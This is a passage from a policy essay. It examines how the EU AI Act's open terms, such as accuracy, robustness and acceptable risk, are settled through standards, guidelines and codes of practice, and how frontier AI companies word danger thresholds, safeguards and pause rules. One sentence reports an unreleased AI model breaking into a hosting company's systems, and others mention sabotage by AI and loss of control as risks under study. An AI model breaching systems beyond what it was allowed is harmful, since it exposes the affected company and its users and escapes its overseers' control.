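Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade-union publication, notes that work in progress is confidential. Even a head count would not settle the matter, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The Commission reports that long procedures and the cost of taking part are among the main obstacles for the publicly funded groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms. These groups still have some influence; Small Business Standards, for example, chairs the working group on risk management and quality management.

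Commission officials attend as observers without votes and don't draft anything. Their power comes at the end, when they decide whether to cite a standard in the EU's Official Journal. Many companies had hoped that an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, would satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. The Commission decided that it would not, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. The Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which a company could manage well while still selling a product that hurts people.

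The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. It found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but it encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

The committee has been slow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models.

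### "Accuracy" and "robustness" on their way to a standard

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows why that measure is not enough, using the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well.

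Suppose that 100,000 people use such an app and 200 of them have melanoma. Three versions of it might perform like this:

| Version | Cancers found | Healthy people told they may have cancer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no cancer" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Cautious about raising alarms | 180 | 3,000 | 97.0% |
| Quick to raise alarms | 196 | 10,000 | 90.0% |

The useless version has the best score. Of the other two, the quick version finds 16 more cancers but worries 7,000 more healthy people, about 440 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless visit to a doctor, and we can't determine that by measuring the app.

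The Commission knew that the statistical meaning was too narrow. In its request to the standards bodies, it explains that "accuracy" in the Act refers to how well a system performs its intended task, and that providers must assess it in light of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This rules out the version that always answers "no cancer", but leaves open the choice between the other two.

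Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the decision into four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what score is good enough. JTC 21 is writing a shared standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, which will cover how to select and validate measures and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to secure "procedural compliance" and to leave the value judgments to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions and that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses. They base this forecast on the Commission's request and earlier standards, and it could prove partly wrong once the final text is published.

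"Robustness" raises the same difficulty. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that an existing technical report on neural networks defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. The paper instead asks which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against what kind of change. For the melanoma app, the answer might be that the share of cancers it finds should hold steady when people take photographs with old phones or in yellow light. A self-driving car also needs protection from people who deliberately try to fool it, but that protection may not matter for software that forecasts the spread of a virus.

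Tamponi and colleagues think the planned standards are too general to help providers with such details. They propose one standard for shared principles and terms, more specific standards for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests. The app's maker would then know which photographs to test, but someone would still have to decide whether a drop from 180 detected cancers to 170 in poor light is tolerable.

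The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes a procedural standard more likely. Two of its criteria are that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting legal requirements. If the committee wrote that an app must find at least 90% of melanomas, it would be interpreting "appropriate", but if it wrote that the provider must choose and justify a minimum, it would leave the important choice to the provider. The easiest way to satisfy both criteria is to specify exactly how providers must make such choices without specifying what they must choose.

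### Commission guidelines

The Commission also interprets the Act through guidelines, which its officials write after public consultation and with advice from a board of member-state representatives. Guidelines can turn an open term into something close to a rule. For example, the Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality". In July 2025 the Commission suggested that a model would normally qualify if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it could generate language or turn text into images or video.

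Guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it calls the guidelines a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which it expects national authorities to follow. For most companies, the guidelines therefore carry nearly as much weight as law, because few want to be the test case.

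The guidelines that companies needed most were late. The Act required the Commission to explain, with practical examples, which systems are high-risk and which are not by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and a final version was expected by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026). IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the delay played a key role in speeding up a wider postponement that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for.

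Legislators granted that postponement in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the main high-risk duties:

- from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications;
- from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

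In the amending law, legislators blamed the delay on late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They did not postpone the Commission's duty to issue the classification guidelines, so the guidelines are overdue. They also gave the Commission new deadlines of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with other product laws and 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale.

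The postponement increases the number of systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules even after the rules start. The rules do not apply to a system already on the market by then, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirement for "appropriate" accuracy. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

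In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could make the same complaint, since the new law does little to settle the Act's open terms.

### The code of practice and "acceptable" risk

The code of practice covers general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate soon after.

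The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act, but the law doesn't presume that a developer who follows the code does so. The Digital Omnibus confirmed this and removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU. Signing still has advantages, because the Commission has to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

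The Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The code's chapter on safety and security supplies a test: a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are "acceptable". The signatory also decides what "acceptable" means, within limits:

- For four risks that the code names (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), it must define tiers based on what the model can do.
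- The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.
- The company must explain how it will use them, justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin.

When writing its risk tiers for cyberattacks, one developer might decide that the risk becomes unacceptable when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Another might set a much lower threshold, such as a model that halves the time a skilled attacker needs. Both tiers are measurable and both developers can write a justification, so the first could sell a model that the second would withhold.

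This is still stricter than the Seoul commitments, which said that companies "should" explain their thresholds. Signatories must send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office doesn't approve the documents in advance, but it can reject a poor justification when it checks whether the company has complied with the Act. The first developer in the example can't be sure that the AI Office will accept its reading of "acceptable". In practice, though, that reading may stand if the AI Office lacks the staff or the evidence to challenge it.

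The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. Google signed despite complaining that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected to the copyright chapter as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the Act.

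Meta has reason to worry about the code going beyond the Act, because its unelected drafters would then be exceeding their mandate to interpret the law. But refusing the code does not reduce the legal uncertainty that Meta also complained about. The Act still binds the company, which now has to defend its own reading of the same open terms without an agreed text to cite. xAI's partial signature suggests that the word "acceptable" was not the main obstacle, at least for a company that could define it for itself.

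### Providers as judges of their own systems

Providers of high-risk systems also get to interpret the rules first. Most providers whose systems are on the Act's list can check their own compliance without an outside assessor. The melanoma app would probably need one, because EU law on medical devices usually requires it. A provider can also decide that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a "narrow procedural task".

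Companies found the category difficult even before legislators added that exemption. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps businesses adopt AI, tried to classify 106 systems under the draft Act:

| Result | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Not high-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. The unclear cases came mainly from critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. appliedAI did not choose the systems at random, so the percentages are weak evidence about the whole market, and an organisation that works for industry has some interest in showing that a law is confusing. But the people who classified the systems knew both the systems and the draft, and a small company without lawyers would have been unlikely to do better.

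The Act's text has changed a good deal since the 2023 study, so the 40% figure does not describe the present Act. The exemption settles some easy cases, such as a tool that only converts job applications into a standard format, though companies now have to work out what "narrow" means. The Digital Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that saves electricity in a lift would normally fall outside the definition, but not if a fault could make the brakes overheat. The Commission's draft guidelines also give worked examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, which were not available to the 2023 study. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification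 of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, presents the guidelines as help for market surveillance authorities as well as companies.

These decisions have become harder for outsiders to check. A provider that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required the database entry to include a short summary of the provider's reasons, but the Digital Omnibus removed that requirement to reduce paperwork. A journalist or a rejected job applicant can still look up which condition the company relied on, but not why it thought its system met that condition. An authority can ask for the full reasoning if it has a reason to be suspicious.

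### Courts

Only the courts can settle an open term for everyone, and they rule last. If a national authority ordered the melanoma app off the market for poor accuracy, the company could challenge the order in a national court. That court could ask the EU's Court of Justice what "appropriate" means, and would then apply the answer to the facts. The Court of Justice would probably list factors to weigh rather than set a minimum percentage. It usually takes more than a year to answer such questions, and the duty doesn't apply to medical products until August 2028, so the app's maker can hardly expect an answer before 2030.

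The judges also have power over the other interpreters. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines that the AI Office imposes. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it, so the Court can interpret the standard itself. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read such standards. The Commission maintains that this does not extend to drafts, minutes or the drafters' names. Under that position, the public will be able to see what JTC 21 decided about accuracy, but not who argued for it or what the committee rejected.

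### How a company's procedures can become the law

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent three decades studying what organisations do with a vague law. Her main case was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited employers from discriminating by race or sex but did not define discrimination. Edelman described a process with several steps:

1. Employers did not know what would satisfy the law, so they created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures.
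2. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as protection against lawsuits, often before any court had said that they were.
3. As most large employers adopted them, the measures came to look like what a responsible employer does.
4. Judges began to treat the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, frequently without asking whether it worked.

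Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the content of the law comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to regulate. The US Supreme Court openly took the last step in 1998, when it ruled in two harassment cases that an employer could defend itself partly by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. The usual proof became a complaint procedure that the employee had unreasonably failed to use.

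Edelman and colleagues (2011) examined about a thousand federal court decisions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more willing to defer to employers' structures without examining their quality. This supports the theory, but a pattern in court opinions can't show what would have happened under a more precise statute, or that the procedures were worthless. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied more than 700 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, while making a particular person or committee responsible for the results did more. A judge who checks only whether a procedure exists will not learn whether it works.

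The AI Act could produce the same result faster. American judges took decades to defer to employers' procedures, but the presumption of conformity writes deference into the law from the start. If the accuracy standard turns out as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the maker of the melanoma app could follow every step, document its reasons for accepting 20 missed cancers in 200, and be presumed to comply. An inspector would then find it easier to check that the document exists than to ask whether 20 is too many. The code of practice encourages the same habit by having developers justify "acceptable" risk in writing.

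The Act provides checks that were missing when employers invented their own grievance procedures. Officials review a harmonised standard before it has legal effect, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it afterwards. The documents are also useful in themselves, because nobody outside the company could argue that the app maker's figure of 20 was too high if it had not been written down. Edelman's work is best read as a warning to inspectors and judges about how to treat such documents.

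### What can be said for delegation

Legislators had good reasons not to define "accuracy" themselves. The same article covers software that grades exams, ranks job applicants and reads medical scans, and few members of the European Parliament could say how often each should be allowed to fail. Standards committees include people who test such systems professionally. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with advanced technical skills and industry experience. Deciding how to measure errors does require that expertise, but deciding how many missed cancers are too many requires it much less. Patients and doctors have at least as much to contribute to that question as engineers.

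Delegation is not always faster than legislation, although speed is another reason to delegate. The experts finished the code of practice in a little over nine months, but JTC 21 needed almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request to the first published standard. In the meantime, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and Council negotiated and published it by July 2026. Changing a date is easier than writing a specification, but anyone who hands a term to a committee because legislation is slow should still check how quickly that committee has worked before. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

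The strongest argument for delegation is that delegated answers are easier to correct. If researchers discover next year that a popular robustness test is useless, the Commission can rewrite a guideline without reopening the Act, which might put every other compromise up for renegotiation. The drawback is that a company can lobby for a looser guideline just as easily, and with fewer people watching.

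### Name, date and default

A drafter who leaves a term open can still decide who will settle its meaning, by when, and what happens if they don't.

Naming the interpreter works best if the drafter also divides the question. For the melanoma app, a standards committee could decide how to count missed cancers and which patients to test. A public health authority, after hearing from patients and doctors, could set the minimum share of cancers that an app must find. The Act gives the first task to the standards bodies but doesn't assign the second to anyone in particular, so it falls to the provider.

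Deadlines need to bind the bodies that interpret the law, not only the companies waiting for an answer. The Act set deadlines for the classification guidelines and the code, and the Commission set one for the standards in its request to CEN and CENELEC. The bodies responsible missed all three. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came ten weeks late, but still three weeks before the duties it explained were to start on 2 August. Those duties would have started without it, and the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if there was no adequate code by then. This fallback may not be the only reason the drafters finished before the duties began, because a code may have been easier to write than a family of technical standards.

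The standards also had a fallback. Article 41 says the Commission "may" write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, so the fallback was itself discretionary. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to use it, and legislators postponed the high-risk duties instead. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, the Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have let the duties start earlier if the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with dates in 2027 and 2028 as the limit. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, which give companies more certainty and mean that delays in a standards committee can no longer affect when the duties start unless legislators step in again.

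Drafters have several defaults to choose from:

| If the answer is late | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The duty waits | No company has to guess | Anyone who dislikes the duty gains from delay |
| The duty applies with the term still open | Pressure on everyone to finish | Careful companies may overspend while careless ones guess low |
| Another body writes the answer | The text gets a meaning | The second body may lack the expertise, or the will |
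| A crude interim rule applies | People have protection from the first day | The rule will be wrong for some products |
| An outside assessor must approve each system | Companies don't judge themselves | Slow and expensive, and assessors may disagree |

Many members of JTC 21 work for companies that will have to follow the standards it writes, and when the work ran late, those companies got another 12 to 16 months before the duties applied. There is no good evidence that the members delayed on purpose, but a drafter should avoid a default that rewards the people whose work is overdue.

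The Act already contains a better incentive for a small group of products. Providers of systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. If no such standards or common specifications exist when the duties begin, these providers must use an outside assessor, which gives them a strong reason to want the standards finished.

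## Writing danger thresholds and stopping rules in company safety frameworks

A company that writes its own safety framework doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so it can make each term as precise as it likes. It also interprets those terms afterwards, often while a finished model is waiting for release. Its drafters must choose what counts as dangerous, which test detects it, what safeguard it requires, when work must stop, who decides, and how the text may change.

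In early December 2026, the latest versions of the three best-known frameworks were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.4 (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* version 2 (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
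|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels", plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Safeguard | Protections at least as robust as today's | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A written safety case |
| What stops, and when | Development and deployment, in two scenarios that depend on rivals | Development at the Critical level, until standards exist | Broad deployment, until the safety case is approved |
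| Who decides | The chief executive and one designated officer | The company's leadership, on advice | An internal governance body |

### Defining the danger

Anthropic's first threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second threshold concerns novel weapons and requires that the model be able to replace one of a small number of leading specialists. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number, millions of dollars as an example of the attackers' budget, and Covid-19 as a yardstick for the harm. These examples don't turn the threshold into a rule, but they make it harder for the company to argue later that it meant only a plague worse than any in history.

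OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates two alternative conditions for the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, "without human intervention", find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. "Without human intervention" is fairly clear, but "many" and "hardened" are not. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red line. That depends partly on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, which a reader can't determine from the definition.

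Drafters also choose which dangers to leave out. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that many problems of persuasion need a society-wide response, but objects that the old Critical level described persuasion so extreme that society could not have coped even with advance warning. Removing the category had limited effect, because the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in summer 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of its four risks.

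Numbers don't always make a threshold clear. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost ("within a factor of 5"), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automation. Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81, though a casual reader might expect 18.

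The threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers noticed this could refer either to growth in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. These differ because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 chose the first meaning. Version 3.4 addressed a case that neither version had settled, in which AI tools speed up research but something else, perhaps a chip shortage, slows it by as much. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a constant rate gives no strong reason to expect faster progress later. Someone who fears self-improving AI could reply that the threshold would then miss AI's contribution to research speed until the shortage ended. The company admits that the threshold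 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

None of this looks strategic. The two meanings in version 3.0 were an ordinary mistake, which Anthropic corrected within six weeks of publication.

### Choosing the test

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, specified evaluations in advance. Version 2.0, in October 2024, instead required the company to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger requires, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Putting the burden of proof on the company was an improvement, but outsiders could no longer tell in advance which result would count as a failure.

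When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also listed the places where it had fallen short of the old text:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
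- In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned, a margin between the tested model and a dangerous one.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months. The first lapse supports the argument for flexibility, since the extra three days were spent improving the tests. But Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because the rule set a specific deadline, which a duty to test "regularly" would not do.

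For the buffer, Anthropic had promised a measurement it did not know how to make. Its techniques could not predict with confidence how far a model was from danger, so staff relied on observation and rough estimates.

By 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research, but added that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than the previous one. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it tightened its security before it had a final answer.

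Both companies acted as soon as they could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. A drafter can require this by making the duty apply when a company "cannot rule out" a capability. The phrase still calls for judgment, but doubt then leads to more caution. If the duty applies only when a model "has reached" a threshold, a company can keep testing for as long as the results are unclear.

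Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations, which are meant to flag a dangerous capability before a model has it. It combines these with broader assessments that end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). This wording commits the company to deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but not to a standard for deciding.

### Setting the safeguard

The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For familiar chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its current protections, including filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", a system that already exists. The company can change the details as long as the protection doesn't get weaker. This is a good way to write a minimum standard in a young field,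 because an auditor can compare the new filter with the old one without deciding what "robust" means in general.

The recommendation in the industry column is that developers give a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This standard is more ambitious and much more open-ended. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments. It expects to meet the recommendation for familiar weapons but does not guarantee that it will.

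OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with High capability needs them before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as setting stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from the time, prefers the new structure to the old one but finds that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance is required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair, because "sufficiently" has no meaning until someone decides how sure the company must be. Both a filter that stops 90 percent of attacks in the company's own tests and one that has survived months of outside attack could count as sufficient.

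Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI is moving toward a similar requirement for training. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so the specification is deferred, with no date set.

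### The stopping rule

OpenAI has the bluntest stopping rule of the three. If a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" suitable for that level. Unlike many pledges, the rule covers training as well as release. But the word "specified", read literally, would let OpenAI end the halt just by writing the standards down. The separate duty to have safeguards during development would still apply, but it is qualified by the word "sufficiently".

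Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply the rule:

1. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
2. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.
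3. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards for releasing it.

The sentence can be read in two ways. On the cautious reading, the rule applied from 7 August, and OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had finished its standards. On the permissive reading, the rule applied only from 1 September, when the company reached a firm conclusion, and OpenAI did not have to stop because it had its standards by then. The permissive reading lets a company pass the most dangerous level in its own framework without ever stopping development completely.

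OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Critical rule did not clearly require either step, so OpenAI was stricter in practice than in its written framework. The same has since been true of Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's main check comes later. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve a model's safety case before the model can be broadly deployed. The word "broadly" leaves the scope unclear, since a company could use a model widely among its own staff, or give it to selected customers, before the check applies.

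### Anthropic's promise to pause

No promise in these frameworks has had more attention than Anthropic's undertaking to pause, which was unusually firm at first.

| Version | What Anthropic undertook |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
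| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay in two scenarios, both of which depend on what rivals are doing |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two scenarios; to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version of Anthropic's policy as an "if-then" promise. The promise still depended on the word "adequate", but it had no exception for an ordinary commercial race, so a pause would have remained mandatory even if a competitor's progress made it more expensive.

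Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that it had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" to judge than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026, in the post introducing version 3.0). A rule to stop at a threshold works badly if a company's staff can't tell where the threshold is. The second was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

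A company can fix an ambiguous threshold by writing a clearer one, or by treating any doubt about whether it has been crossed as a crossing. Ambiguity doesn't explain why the duty to pause should depend on competitors, so that change rests entirely on the collective action argument.

The two remaining scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

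Neither scenario is likely to apply often. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. The second scenario doesn't apply if even one close competitor is careless, or merely secretive. The policy contains no promise to delay in the remaining situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is not safe, even though this situation is both the most likely and the most dangerous. Anthropic openly calls the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

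After readers commented on version 3.0, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The company accurately called this a clarification, since nobody had doubted that a private company may stop its own work. The phrase "strongly consider" adds a duty to think about pausing. Employees might cite it in an internal argument, but the company would still meet this commitment if it considered a pause briefly and rejected it.

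Critics dispute the premise that one developer's pause would achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States could resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. On this view, restraint is partly a signal, and can be worthwhile even if competitors don't copy it at once. But the argument is stronger for a government than for a company, because a company that pauses alone can't offer a treaty and would probably lose customers to domestic rivals long before its pause influenced Beijing.

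Anthropic's account of its purpose is also in tension with the collective action argument. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company spreads because talented people choose to work there and tell the companies they turned down why. If that works for publishing safety reports, it might work for pausing. Amodei answers that the effect is stronger when the company is ahead, and a long pause would give up the lead. That is plausible, but the public has to trust that keeping the lead is worth more than pausing.

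### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework has the clearest example of a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). The company attached four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

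Before OpenAI did this, a footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 enlarged this exception. Google DeepMind's framework states that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely. It does not make the measures conditional on wide adoption, but someone could later use the statement to argue for an exception.

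A hypothetical example illustrates the case for such clauses. Three developers have equally capable models, and each blocks 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. A fourth releases an equally good model that blocks only 50. Anyone the first three refuse can go to the fourth, so their strict filters now protect very few people. The filters still turn away honest biologists by mistake, and those biologists become the fourth company's customers. A developer that keeps its strict filter therefore loses customers while adding little to public safety. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's version of this argument, that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and its proposal that all developers adopt the same limits.

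The same figures can be used to argue against OpenAI's clause. Under it, the first developer could lower its filter's block rate to 60% and still be more protective than the fourth. If the second and third have copied the clause, they can do the same, and successful attempts at the three companies would rise from 5 in every 100 to 40. Each could honestly conclude that it had added little to the overall risk, because attackers already had the fourth model. If the fourth company then repairs its filter, or a government orders its model off the market, the other three become the main source of danger, and OpenAI's published conditions do not require a return to the old standard.

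The conditions have some value, particularly the required public acknowledgement, since a company that wants to relax its safeguards has to announce it and face questions. But OpenAI itself decides what is "comparable" and whether an increase in risk is "meaningful", and it may know little about a rival's internal protections. A drafter who wants to keep the clause could require the company to publish its evidence about the rival, limit the adjustment to the capability concerned, and let it expire after 90 days unless the company justifies it again. The expiry matters most because it restores the stricter level for everyone by default.

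Under Anthropic's current scenarios, the company's obligations start low and increase when competitors behave well, whereas OpenAI's start high and can be reduced under its clause. If every company in the race is careful, the two designs could lead to the same conduct. If one competitor is careless, OpenAI would have to declare an exception, while Anthropic would only have to notice that its condition was not met. OpenAI's design is therefore more accountable, even though it attracted more criticism.

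### Who decides

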